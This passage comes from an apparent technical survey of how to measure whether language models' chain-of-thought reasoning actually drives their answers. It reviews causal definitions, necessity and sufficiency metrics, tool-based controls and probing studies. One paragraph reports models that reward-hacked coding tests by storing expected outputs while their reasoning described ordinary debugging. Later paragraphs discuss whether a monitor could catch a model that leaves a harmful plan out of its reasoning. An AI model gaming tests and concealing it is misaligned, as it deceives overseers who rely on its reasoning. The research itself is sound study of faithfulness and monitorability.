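2. Under some contingency, the outcome would not have happened without the event but would still have happened with it. The contingency must not interfere with the process that actually led to the outcome.
3. The event contains nothing superfluous. Otherwise "dropping a match and sneezing" would count as a cause.

For the sum, let Q be 1 if the model can read the question when it answers, and R be 1 if it can read the written steps. Then

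$$\text{the model answers } 42 \iff Q = 1 \text{ or } R = 1.$$

The answer depends on R when Q is set to 0 and on Q when R is set to 0, so the steps and the question are both causes. The usual remedy for redundancy is therefore to keep one route disabled while testing the other. Otherwise, a model that can still read the question can make up for anything the experimenter removes from the steps.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, allows fewer contingencies, letting an experimenter freeze other variables only at their actual values. The question was readable, so Q must stay at 1, and the steps alone are no longer a cause. The question and the steps together are the cause, and each is part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because, under the earlier definition, each match is a cause whether the fire needs both matches or only one, so that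 definition doesn't distinguish the two situations.

Whether something counts as a cause also depends on which variables the causal model includes. Halpern shows that if the causal model of the forest fire records whether the fire came from one source or both, each source becomes a cause again, because without it the fire would have started in a different way. For the sum, researchers therefore have to decide whether they care only that the answer was 42 or also how the language model arrived at it.

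### Which route the model actually used

In Halpern and Pearl's example of preemption, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. If we record only who threw, the equation is the same as for the arsonists, and both throws count as causes. Halpern and Pearl add variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was the cause. Taking away Billy's throw changes nothing, because Suzy's rock still hits.

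To establish preemption, we need a variable that differs according to which cause acted, such as the side from which a bullet entered the body in a court case. Deleting text from a prompt doesn't provide one, because it can show only that the remaining text is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a model always takes its answer from the question and uses the steps only if the question is missing. Hiding the question makes the steps matter, just as removing Suzy makes Billy's throw matter, even though the model didn't use the steps in the original run.

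Changing the steps is more informative than deleting them:

| Model | Steps deleted | Question hidden | Steps changed to imply 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the steps, with the question as a backup | 42 | 42 | 43 |
| Uses the question, with the steps as a backup | 42 | 42 | 42 |

Only the known-target edit in the last column separates the two models. The first relies on its steps by this report's definition, even though deleting them has no effect. The edit also has a weakness, because it creates a contradiction that wasn't in the original run. The model may respond by changing whether it uses the input or its steps, as GPT-OSS-20B seemed to do with the altered sums of Kang and colleagues.

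Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, looked for internal evidence in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using 15 grade-school mathematics problems. The model's leading prediction settled by layer 7 of 28, but the activations at the answer were most similar to those at the reasoning in layer 26. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the model had determined its answer before information from the reasoning arrived, which would be a case of preemption. But similarity is a poor indicator of when information arrives, because the answer's activations could have received information about a number in the steps much earlier without becoming similar to the activations at those steps. Patching the reasoning tokens in the first few layers would be a better test.

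### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* separates three properties that reasoning can have. With X for the input, M for the reasoning and Y for the answer, they are:

$$\text{sufficiency: } H(Y \mid M) \text{ is low}, \qquad \text{completeness: } I(X; Y \mid M) \approx 0,$$

$$\text{necessity: } Y \text{ depends causally on } M.$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so reasoning is sufficient if someone who knows it can predict the answer. I is conditional mutual information, which measures how much the input adds to that prediction. Reasoning is complete if it already contains everything in the input that bears on the answer. It is necessary if changing it would change the answer. The steps of the easy sum are sufficient and complete, but they fail a deletion test of necessity because the answer stays the same when they are removed.

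The paper describes the three properties as logically independent, which isn't quite right. By definition,

$$I(X;Y \mid M) = H(Y \mid M) - H(Y \mid X, M) \le H(Y \mid M),$$

so perfectly sufficient reasoning is automatically complete, at least if we measure both properties on the same model and questions. The reverse doesn't hold. If a model answers at random whatever the input, even meaningless reasoning is complete, because the input has nothing to add.

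Sufficiency and completeness also describe what an observer would see without intervening. A model that works out every sum directly from the input and then writes matching steps scores perfectly on both. A failure of completeness is evidence of a direct route from the input to the answer, but such a route can exist even when completeness holds.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, define necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, adapting Pearl's definitions. Let y be the correct answer, m the chain of thought, and m′ the chain that results when someone replaces one step and a model rewrites everything after it. In simplified notation,

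$$\text{PS} = P(Y_{m} = y \mid Y \neq y), \qquad \text{PN} = P(Y_{m'} \neq y \mid Y = y), \qquad \text{PNS} = P(Y_{m} = y,\ Y_{m'} \neq y).$$

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that supplying the chain would turn a wrong answer into the right one. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that replacing the step would spoil a right answer. PNS is the chance that the model is right with the original chain and wrong with the altered one. If the original chain always leads to the right answer, PNS reduces to

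$$\text{PNS} = 1 - P(Y_{m'} = y).$$

If 3 of 10 rewritten chains still reach the right answer, the step scores 0.7.

PS is undefined for the easy sum, because a model that is always right gives no wrong answer to correct. In practice, Yu and colleagues count a chain as sufficient if it leads to the right answer, without checking whether the model would have been right anyway. By that test the chain is sufficient, but PNS is zero because the model gets the sum right even if the steps are changed or removed.

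A score of zero is what Yu and colleagues want here, because they use PNS to remove steps that a model can do without. They replace each step in turn, require the new text to differ in meaning from the old, and drop steps that score below a threshold. A second model rates the rewritten chains for coherence as well as correctness, so the measured score is not exactly the probability in the formula. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-72B when it wrote its own replacements:

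| Benchmark | Steps per chain, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| AIME (mathematics competition) | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |

The procedure prunes only chains that reach the right answer, and on AIME just 16.7% did, so there was little to prune. The results are therefore weak evidence that competition problems, unlike easy ones, lack redundant steps. The accuracy figures need similar caution because the procedure receives the correct answer as an input.

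### Damaging the context as well as the step

A step can be redundant because an earlier step contains the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, designed a test for this. They change the numbers in a step by 1 to 3, ask for the answer immediately afterwards, and compare the probability of the model's original answer, y*, with and without the change. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. If s is the original step and s′ the altered one, the two effects are

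$$\text{necessity} = P(y^* \mid \text{intact}, s) - P(y^* \mid \text{intact}, s'),$$
$$\text{sufficiency} = P(y^* \mid \text{damaged}, s) - P(y^* \mid \text{damaged}, s'),$$

and the True-Thinking Score (TTS) is the average of their absolute values.

Suppose a model checks a long calculation in its last step. With the earlier working intact, the probability of its answer is 0.98 with the check and 0.97 with an altered check, so the necessity effect is 0.01. With the earlier working damaged, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.20, so the sufficiency effect is 0.60. The score is the average of the two effects, 0.305. A test of necessity alone would have missed this check, although the model can use it to recover from errors. Zhao and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues test each step only with the earlier ones intact.

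Scores were mostly very low. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model averaged about 0.03 on AIME, with 6.4% of steps scoring above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues call the low-scoring steps "decorative".

The damaged context doesn't solve the problem of the easy sum, because the question stays visible in both conditions. If the model can add 17 and 25 directly, the probability of 42 stays near 1 in all four cases and every step scores zero. The test can detect redundancy between steps, but not between the steps and the question. A zero shows that the model follows the question when the steps conflict with it, but not that the model couldn't have used the steps, or that they played no part when they agreed with the question.

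Asking for the answer immediately after each step also underestimates the influence of some kinds of steps. A sentence like "Let me try another method" can't make an answer more likely until the model has tried the method. In the resampling experiments, such plans were among the most influential sentences.

Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that their score reflects how the model processes a step. They computed the average difference between the activations at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added it to the activations at a wrong step that the model had ignored. On one set of competition problems, this turned 55.0% of the 7-billion-parameter model's right answers wrong, compared with 4.0% for a random change of the same size. The model could apparently use steps it had been ignoring, as we would expect if they were a backup. Selecting steps by necessity alone gave weaker results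 on MATH, changing 10.0% of answers instead of 38.0% in one test and 41.6% instead of 62.5% in another, so the damaged context seems to add information.

They also trained a model on chains with the lower-scoring half of their steps removed, and report that this shortened its reasoning by 66%. Their table shows a 33% reduction on MATH, from 732 tokens to 488, with accuracy unchanged at 88%.

### When sufficiency counts against a step

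Basu and Chakraborty treat sufficiency in the opposite way. They delete one sentence at a time to measure necessity, show the model one sentence at a time to measure sufficiency, and multiply:

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency}).$$

A reasoning sentence that is enough by itself to produce the answer raises the True-Thinking Score but lowers Basu and Chakraborty's score. When they tested GPT-5.4 on whether film reviews were positive or negative, deleting a sentence changed 0.1% of answers, and a single sentence was enough 98.2% of the time, so their score was zero. But a model that can judge the review directly will give the same answer whichever sentence it is shown, so the 98.2% is weak evidence of what the sentences contributed.

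They acknowledge that redundant reasoning would look decorative on their test and try to rule it out with a bound, but the bound doesn't support their conclusion. If a model has k routes to an answer, each enough by itself, they argue that necessity can be at most 1/k. They infer that a necessity of 0.1% would take at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if necessity is at most 1/k, a necessity of 0.1% means that k is at most 1,000, so two routes are compatible with it. With two independent routes, deleting a step from one never changes the answer.

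Their results for Kimi-K2.5 show that deleting one sentence at a time can miss a model's dependence on its reasoning as a whole. On grade-school mathematics, the model was right 96% of the time with reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting one sentence changed only 1.4% of answers. *LIFT* (2025) points out that cutting off the rest of a chain, as in early answering, avoids this problem because it tests whether the removed steps are collectively necessary. But Kimi gave its original answer 90.9% of the time when shown only one sentence of its reasoning. An arbitrary sentence can hardly contain the whole solution, so the 2% accuracy without reasoning may partly reflect how the model responds when asked to answer immediately.

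The study's highest score is also doubtful. On film reviews, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3% and a sufficiency of 1.6%, which Basu and Chakraborty interpret as genuine reasoning. With only two possible answers, a model that guessed would match its original answer about half the time, so a sufficiency of 1.6% suggests that many outputs were missing or unreadable.

### Blocking attention to the question or the reasoning

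*Faithfulness as Information Flow* disables each route inside the model. Blocking attention from the answer to the question leaves only the reasoning to read, and blocking it from the answer to the reasoning leaves only the question. The paper compares the resulting answer probabilities with the ordinary ones, using KL divergence:

$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(Y \mid X, M)\ \|\ p(Y \mid M)\,\big], \qquad \text{KL-Nec} = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(Y \mid X, M)\ \|\ p(Y \mid X)\,\big].$$

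KL-DE measures the direct effect of the question, so a low value indicates completeness. A high KL-Nec indicates necessity. Here are three invented cases, with all wrong answers treated as one outcome:

| Case | Probability of the right answer: normal / question blocked / reasoning blocked | KL-DE | KL-Nec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| Long multiplication | 0.98 / 0.97 / 0.10 | 0.002 | 2.16 |
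| Easy sum with irrelevant reasoning | 0.98 / 0.10 / 0.96 | 2.16 | 0.006 |

KL-Nec alone can't distinguish the two easy sums, and KL-DE alone can't distinguish the easy sum with proper working from the long multiplication. Using both measures separates all three. When a model is confident and both values are near zero, the input or the reasoning alone would have been enough to produce the answer.

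The separation isn't perfect, because the reasoning tokens can still attend to the question. A model could compute 42 at the tokens of an irrelevant sentence and pass it to the answer through their activations. KL-DE would then be low even though the words contributed nothing. To rule this out, an experimenter could remove the question from the prompt and have the model process the reasoning again.

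The paper favors a second pair of measures, partly because KL-Nec ranked two models in the wrong order in the paper's own validation. Both use the gradient of the answer's loss at each token, which measures how sensitive that loss is to a tiny change in the token's representation. Grad-DE is the question's share of the total, and Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share. Because they are shares of one total, they can't both be near zero unless the answer's own tokens account for almost all of it. An easy sum that the model could answer from either the question or the steps alone could therefore get the same shares as a hard problem that needs both.

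### Which property for which purpose

Explaining a particular answer requires an account of actual causation. We have to know which route the model used in that run, and text edits alone may not reveal it. If both routes operated, the steps can be a fair explanation even if they weren't necessary. Halpern and Pearl observe that when either of two matches would have burned the forest, citing one is a reasonable explanation, but when the fire needed both, the explanation has to include both. If the direct route preempted the steps, however, citing the steps would be wrong, even if they look sensible.

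Predicting the effect of a human's correction requires a different test. A teacher who changes an entry in a grading form leaves the student's answer in the prompt, so the experimenter should leave it there too and check whether the grade changes to match the new entry. A sufficiency test that hides the input would overstate the correction's effect. A necessity test that deletes the entry could understate it, because a model that can also grade directly from the student's answer may use a changed entry but give the same grade when the entry is missing.

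Jia and Mu offer their experiment as a guide to what happens when someone edits a model's reasoning by hand. On grade-school mathematics, they classed 94.5% of continuations as silently ignoring the damaged step, but that label depends heavily on the judging model's instructions. Under four different sets of instructions, the judging model counted between 4.0% and 89.2% of recovered continuations as silent across all their benchmarks. The share of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, 3.9%, didn't depend on the judge, but it describes how the model treats planted errors. The model may treat genuine corrections differently.

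Monitoring depends first on completeness, because whatever determined the answer must appear in the text. In another experiment in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, models learned to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. Many wrote programs that only stored the expected test results. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the models' reasoning almost never mentioned this and described routine debugging instead. When the training updates used only the reasoning tokens, the models still cheated, but their reasoning usually showed it.

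Jia and Mu overstate their case that monitoring fails on both easy and hard tasks. They argue that the model ignores its reasoning on easy tasks, so the text gives a monitor no information. But the steps of the easy sum predict the answer perfectly even if the model never used them. They also argue that on hard tasks the model follows an error before anyone can intervene. But they didn't test a monitor, and one that reads the reasoning before releasing the answer would have time to act.

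Necessity also matters for monitoring, because a model that can't carry out a harmful task without writing out its plan has to put the plan where the monitor can read it. If the model can do the task directly, completeness on ordinary questions offers little reassurance, because the model could still leave the plan out of its reasoning on the harmful task. Testing for this means checking whether the model can still do the harmful task when it can't use any of its reasoning. Deleting single steps doesn't show whether it can do without all of them.

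## Telling bypass from failure to compute

After the edit to the four-item rubric, the form implies a grade of 10. Suppose the model gives a grade of 9. It may have used the form and added up the points wrongly, or it may have graded the student's answer directly, without using the form. A known-target test counts both cases as failures, just as it would if the model repeated its original grade of 7.

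The standard protocol of Somov and colleagues is an in-context evaluation, in which the experimenters put the edited form in the prompt and the model works out the answer itself. A wrong answer is therefore ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the form (bypass) or used it but misapplied the decision function (execution failure). Only bypass is a lack of reliance, and Somov and colleagues acknowledge that their main scores mix the two.

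### Two unknowns in one score

Let r be the probability that the model uses the edited form, and e the probability that it computes the answer correctly when it does. If a model that bypasses the form never hits the target by accident, then

$$P(\text{answer} = C(m^*)) = r \times e.$$

A score of 0.40 could come from a model that ignores half its forms but adds fairly well (r = 0.5, e = 0.8), or from one that uses most of its forms but adds badly (r = 0.8, e = 0.5). A calculator would help the second model much more than the first. From the score alone, we can conclude only that r is at least 0.40, because e can't exceed 1.

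The answers before the edit narrow the range. A bypassing model can still agree with its own form. Let c be the chance of that agreement, and b the chance that a bypassing answer happens to match the edited form. If the model uses the form equally often before and after the edit, and computes equally well, then

$$F_{\text{ID}} = re + (1-r)c, \qquad F_{\text{OOD}} = re + (1-r)b,$$

$$F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{OOD}} = (1-r)(c-b).$$

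The execution errors cancel when $F_{\text{OOD}}$ is subtracted from $F_{\text{ID}}$. Since c − b can't be more than 1, the model bypasses the form on a share of items at least as large as the drop from $F_{\text{ID}}$ to $F_{\text{OOD}}$. Qwen-3 4B fell from 0.92 to 0.74 on chemistry grading, so under these assumptions it bypassed at least 18% of the forms. If b is also zero, r lies between 0.74 and 0.82. On code traces, Qwen3-235B fell from 0.74 to 0.16, which implies bypass on at least 58% of items.

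These estimates are valid only if the model computes as accurately after the edit as before it. Flipping an entry doesn't make a checklist harder to add up, but the flipped entry contradicts the student's answer, and that contradiction may disrupt the calculation.

### Why the gap grows with ordinary mistakes

Somov and colleagues base their main conclusion on a different comparison, the gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$. The gap can't be negative, and mistakes in computing the answer can widen it, as bypass does.

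A model that always uses the form and adds correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors before and after the edit, would have an $F_{\text{ID}}$ of 0.80 and an $F_{\text{Strong}}$ of 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The gap of 0.16 looks like a loss of faithfulness, although the model never bypasses the form. At accuracy e, the gap is e(1 − e), which is 0.09 at 90% accuracy and reaches its maximum of 0.25 at 50%. The average gaps on three of the four tasks were 18 to 23 points, so ordinary mistakes could produce gaps of that size.

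The gap can be split into two parts:

$$F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{Strong}} = (F_{\text{ID}} - F_{\text{OOD}}) + (F_{\text{OOD}} - F_{\text{Strong}}).$$

The first part is the drop after the edit. The second is the share of items that the model failed before the edit and passed after it, and these items are hardly evidence of bypass.

| Model and task | F_ID | F_OOD | F_Strong | Gap | Drop after the edit |
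|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B, grading | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Falcon-3 7B, grading | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Qwen-3 8B, grading | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.11 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B, code traces | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

Qwen-3 4B and Falcon-3 7B have similar gaps on grading, but the drop from following their own form to following the edited one accounts for most of the gap only in Qwen. For both models, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ matches the product of the two separate scores, as it would if the two successes were independent (0.92 × 0.74 = 0.68 for Qwen and 0.76 × 0.72 = 0.55 for Falcon). Knowing that either model agreed with its own form therefore barely helps predict whether it followed the edited one, and the joint score adds no information to the two separate scores.

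The gap between $F_{\text{ID}}$ and $F_{\text{Strong}}$ can grow even when a model improves. Somov and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3 8B on pairs of responses to prefer the one that follows the edited form. On grading, $F_{\text{Strong}}$ rose from 0.52 to 0.73, but $F_{\text{ID}}$ rose from 0.63 to 0.86, so the gap grew from 0.11 to 0.13. On fact-checking, $F_{\text{ID}}$ rose from 0.72 to 0.93 while $F_{\text{Strong}}$ stayed near 0.30. The larger gap on fact-checking is more worrying because the training made the model more consistent but no better at staying consistent after an edit.

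### Handing the calculation to a tool

Somov and colleagues moved the decision function out of the model to remove execution failures. The model writes a tool call, a line of text that runs an outside program. For the two checklist tasks, the call contains the list of true and false entries, and the program turns them into a grade or a verdict. For table queries, the call contains the query word for word, and the program runs it. The instructions tell the model not to work out the result itself. In the intervention, the experimenters supply the edited form followed by the words "Final tool call:", and the program's output counts as the model's answer.

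If arg is what the model passes to the tool before the edit, arg* what it passes afterwards, and exec the tool's result, the revised scores are

$$F_{\text{ID}}^{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\text{exec}(\text{arg}_i) = C(\hat m_i)\big],$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}}^{\text{tool}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\big[\text{exec}(\text{arg}_i) = C(\hat m_i)\ \text{and}\ \text{exec}(\text{arg}^*_i) = C(m^*_i)\big].$$

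The tool applies C exactly, so a mismatch means the model passed the tool something other than the form in its context. A match is slightly weaker evidence, because a list with the wrong items marked true still produces the right chemistry grade if the number of true items is correct.

With the tool, most gaps across eight models and three tasks fell below 0.03. They were at most 0.03 on fact-checking, 0.04 on table queries, and 0.02 on grading for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The exceptions were small models on grading, where Gemma-2 2B still had a gap of 0.26 and Falcon-3 3B had one of 0.18. Somov and colleagues suggest that these models have trouble writing a correct tool call. Falcon's gap without the tool was also 0.18 in the main results, so by that figure the tool did not change it.

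The size of the improvement on fact-checking is unclear because the latest version of the paper gives two sets of starting gaps. Its discussion of the tool gives 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B. The main results table gives 0.41 and 0.17, which are consistent with the scores printed beside them, and it lists no fact-checking gap above 0.41. The text also mentions gaps of up to 0.25 on table queries, but the largest in the results table is 0.13. The text may describe an earlier run. The tool reduced the gap according to both sets of figures, but for Qwen-3 1.7B the reduction was either about 0.6 or less than 0.2.

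A small gap also means little if the model rarely succeeds. Llama-3.2 3B gave the right fact-checking verdict 9% of the time with the tool and 52% of the time without it. There are only two verdicts, so most of its tool calls probably returned nothing usable.

### What else the tool changes

Somov and colleagues infer from the smaller gaps that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty in computing the answer, not from bypass. The tool does remove the arithmetic, but it also removes the model's chance to write a grade of its own. Two very different models would therefore improve in the same way:

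| Model | Writes the grade itself | Calls the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the form but adds badly | often misses 10 | 10 |
| Grades from the student's answer but copies the form on request | 7 | 10 |

The student's answer can affect the grade directly when the model writes the grade, but only by changing the list in the call when the tool produces it. A model that bypasses the form could still mark the third item false again, and the test would catch that. But the easiest way for a model to list the entries of a completed form it has just read is to copy them, so near-perfect scores may only measure copying. Small models also copied wrong final lines in Garcia's experiments, so the fact that a model copies is poor evidence of how it would otherwise reach its answer.

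Using the tool can still make sense in practice. If a school wants a teacher's corrections to count, it should have a program add up the scores on the form. The grade then depends on the form because the school built the system that way, whether or not the model would have relied on the form.

Somov and colleagues' explanations differ by task. On fact-checking, they write that models "appear reluctant to revise a verdict once selected", which describes bypass. They attribute the low scores on code traces to larger models calculating the answer directly, which is also bypass. Yet in their conclusion they call the overall gap "largely computational". That description fits grading best, where a small model may well miscount eight entries.

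The tool suits fact-checking least. The checklists there have between one and seven yes/no answers, so there is hardly any arithmetic to get wrong. The grading instructions define the grade as the number of true items, but the fact-checking instructions call only for a verdict "based on the filled checklist", and the model has to infer the rule from a few examples. A model could use the edited checklist but apply a different rule, for instance by letting one crucial question outweigh the rest. That would be neither bypass nor miscalculation, and the tool would hide it by supplying the rule.

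The accuracy figures offer another check. If models were filling in correct forms and then miscalculating, exact calculation should make their answers more accurate. Averaged over the models, this is what happened:

| Task | Accuracy when the model computes the answer | Accuracy with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Table queries | 0.49 | 0.28 |
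| Code traces | 0.40 | 0.30 |

With the tool, accuracy barely changed on grading and fell on the other tasks. Where a model was right without the tool and wrong with it, its right answer may not have come from its form, as we would expect under bypass. Badly formatted calls and queries that don't run would also lower accuracy, especially on the table task. The results therefore don't prove bypass, but they also don't support the view that arithmetic was the main obstacle.

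### Withholding the input

The missing quantity is e, and an experimenter can measure it by taking away the student's answer. The model receives the instructions and the edited form, and has to give the grade the form implies. With nothing else to grade from, a wrong answer must be an execution failure. Dividing the ordinary score by this one then gives an estimate of r:

$$\hat r = \frac{P(\text{answer} = C(m^*) \mid \text{input shown})}{P(\text{answer} = C(m^*) \mid \text{input withheld})}.$$

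If the model scores 0.40 with the student's answer and 0.80 without it, r is about 0.5. If the model scores 0.40 with the answer and 0.50 without it, r is about 0.8. The two explanations, which couldn't be separated using the original score, therefore give different values of r.

The method works best for the checklists. For code traces and table queries, the experimenter would have to keep the function's last line or the table and remove the rest. A shorter prompt may also make the sum easier, which would raise e and make reliance look too low. Replacing the student's answer with an unrelated passage of the same length would keep the prompts comparable without suggesting a different grade.

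The attention blocking in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* comes closest to this control. The paper measures sufficiency by having a separate reference model predict the answer from the reasoning alone. Using a separate model avoids circularity, since sufficiency here means that the text is informative to a different reader. To estimate e, however, the experimenter has to test the model under study, because another model may be better or worse at addition. The paper also applies these measures to unedited reasoning, where the text and the question usually imply the same answer.

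Garcia recommends the opposite control, which withholds the reasoning and keeps the question. If a model is about as accurate without the reasoning as with it, it may be answering from the question, so its resistance to damaged reasoning isn't evidence about the role of the reasoning. Garcia tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 60 synthetic problems that it usually got wrong from the question alone, using chains that never stated the final answer. Corrupting the first third of the chain cut accuracy by 77 points. Because this control measures only whether the model can get the right answer from the question, it can't rule out a bypass that produces a wrong one. Such wrong answers would be common in chemistry grading, where models without a form were right only 27% of the time. A better comparison would check whether the model's grade after the edit matches the grade it gives with no form.

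### Looking at the wrong answers

Existing results could help distinguish bypass from miscalculation without any new prompts. A model that bypasses the edited rubric should repeat its original answer of 7, while one that miscalculates should give various totals around 10. The protocol records both answers, so researchers could separate failures that repeat the original answer from those that match neither target.

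Bypass is hard to tell from failure to compute in the chemistry task because a counterfactual edit moves the grade by only one point. A model that miscounts a form now worth 6 may land on the original 7 by accident, but miscounts should also produce 5s. If 25% of answers were 7 and 5% were 5, and miscounts were equally likely in both directions, the excess of 7s, about 20% of all answers, would suggest bypass. Edits that move the grade by three or four points would make the distinction much clearer. With only two verdicts, the distinction is impossible, because every wrong answer repeats the original one whenever the edit reverses a verdict the model had matched.

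Execution failures raise the reliance score in damage tests, whereas they lower it in known-target tests. Jia and Mu class a continuation as error propagation when it ends in a wrong answer, so a model that ignores the damaged step but makes a later mistake counts as having followed it. They have some evidence that the class is mostly sound. Words and numbers that appeared only in the damaged step reappeared more often in continuations that went wrong than in those that ignored the damage. The exception is the scoring errors on BIG-Bench Hard, where human annotators reclassified 40% of a sample of 35 such cases as silent bypass. On the arithmetic problems, a changed number implies a particular result, so checking for that result would distinguish following the error from making a new one.

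In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small models from scratch on chains such as 2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96, in arithmetic modulo 97, where −1 becomes 96. They edited a step and compared the model's answer with both the answer that follows from the edit and the original answer. If the edit changes the 18 to 50, a model that uses the step answers 31, and a model that skips it still answers 96.

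When random errors affected 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps in the training data, the model first learned to follow the written step and eventually learned to skip it. In a mixed phase between the two, it gave the right answer when the step agreed with the problem, but spread its probability almost evenly over all 97 numbers when they conflicted.

An answer that matches neither target is therefore not always a miscalculation. Counting it as one would make the model in its mixed phase seem unable to subtract, although it subtracted correctly whenever nothing conflicted. The estimate of r would also be misleading if the model could still subtract with the problem withheld. Its score would be high without the problem and close to zero with it, so r would be near zero, wrongly suggesting that the model didn't use the step. The model must have used it, because its answer became uncertain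 only when the step conflicted with the problem. Wang and colleagues trained these three-layer networks on a single kind of sum, so the results show that such a response is possible, not that it is common in large language models.

Another control would keep the input and vary the difficulty of the calculation, for example by pairing the same student's answer with a rubric of two, four or eight items. If failures come mostly from arithmetic errors, they should almost disappear with two items, but if they come from grading the answer directly, they should persist. Unlike the tool, this control leaves the model free to bypass the form. No study appears to have run it, or to have tested a full-size language model on the same edited forms with and without the input.

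### When models compute their intermediate results

Researchers can also look for the calculation inside the model. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a variable's value from the activations at one position and layer, and recorded when each value first became readable.

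In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe recovered A only 18% of the time before the model began writing its steps, and at least 97% of the time once it was writing them. For B, which takes one addition, the figures were 50% and 100%. In the other models too, probes could read the values reliably only during the written steps. When a problem included an extra equation that the answer didn't need, no probe recovered that equation's value more than 44% of the time.

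Kudo and colleagues then patched in activations from a different problem, one equation and four layers at a time. Patches to the written steps could change the final answer to that of the other problem, while patches to the question had little effect. Patching had the strongest effect at the most recent place where the model had written the value it needed. Patches to the question may have had little effect only because the written steps still contained the original numbers. But the successful patches show that the model followed altered steps when the question implied a different answer.

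On problems like these, the model doesn't seem to have an answer before it writes the steps, so a ready-made answer is unlikely to explain a missed target. The result may not extend to tasks that are easier to answer directly. Kudo and colleagues chose problems that should need step-by-step work, and they point out that probes in other research could predict answers in advance on questions that need only factual or everyday knowledge.

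When Llama-3.2 3B wrote a wrong answer, a probe of its activations had often found the correct value at an earlier point in the output. In one case the correct value of B was 4, and the activations indicated 4 before the model wrote something else. The model had apparently computed the value and then failed to use it, for unknown reasons. An error in the final text therefore doesn't prove that the model couldn't compute the value.

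The same technique could help with the edited rubric. If a model answers 7 and a probe finds 10 in its activations, the model has added up the form correctly, which rules out failure to compute as the reason it kept its grade. On ordinary forms the total and the grade are usually the same number, so a probe trained on them might detect the grade the model was about to give. Training the probe on forms whose totals conflict with the student's answer, or on forms that omit the student's answer, would avoid this. Failing to find 10 would be harder to interpret, since the model might represent the total in a way that a linear probe can't read.

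## What else changes when a step is edited in the prompt

Flipping the third item of the chemistry rubric to true raises the implied grade from 7 to 10, but the form may now credit a point that the student never made. The model can read both the form and the student's answer. If it still gives a 7, it may have ignored the form or failed to add it up, but it may also have compared the form with the answer and rejected the form as wrong.

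In the protocol of Somov and colleagues, a model could reasonably treat an edited item as its own mistake. The edited form appears in the prompt as text the model has just written, and the standard instructions don't mention that anyone might have changed it. A teacher who flips an item presumably has a reason, but the prompt gives the model no way to tell the teacher's correction from its own mistake.

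### Is it wrong to ignore a false step?

Robustness researchers count ignoring a false step as a success. Von Recum and colleagues planted errors in models' reasoning and gave credit for reaching the right answer anyway, because faulty tools or malicious text can introduce similar errors in real use. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) treats a model's failure to correct errors in its own output as a "blind spot". Appending the word "Wait" raised DeepSeek-V3's average accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-V3 could evidently correct many errors that it otherwise left uncorrected. A model that follows a planted error may therefore have failed to check it, and a high reliance score would partly reflect that failure.

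The argument for calling an answer unfaithful when it ignores a step, even if the answer is right, is that people edit steps to steer a model and read them to monitor it. Both uses fail if the model ignores the steps. Xiong and colleagues accept that departing from a draft can improve accuracy, for instance when sound reasoning ends in a wrong conclusion, but they give priority to consistency because they want drafts that people can monitor and control. Han and colleagues likewise allow a model to be faithful but wrong if it follows a flawed argument to the answer that argument supports.

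Both sides can be right, because accuracy and reliance are different properties. But a low score doesn't show whether the model ignored the form or read it and rejected it. A model that rejected the form because it looked mistaken might follow the same form if told that someone had changed it deliberately.

### Telling the model to trust the form

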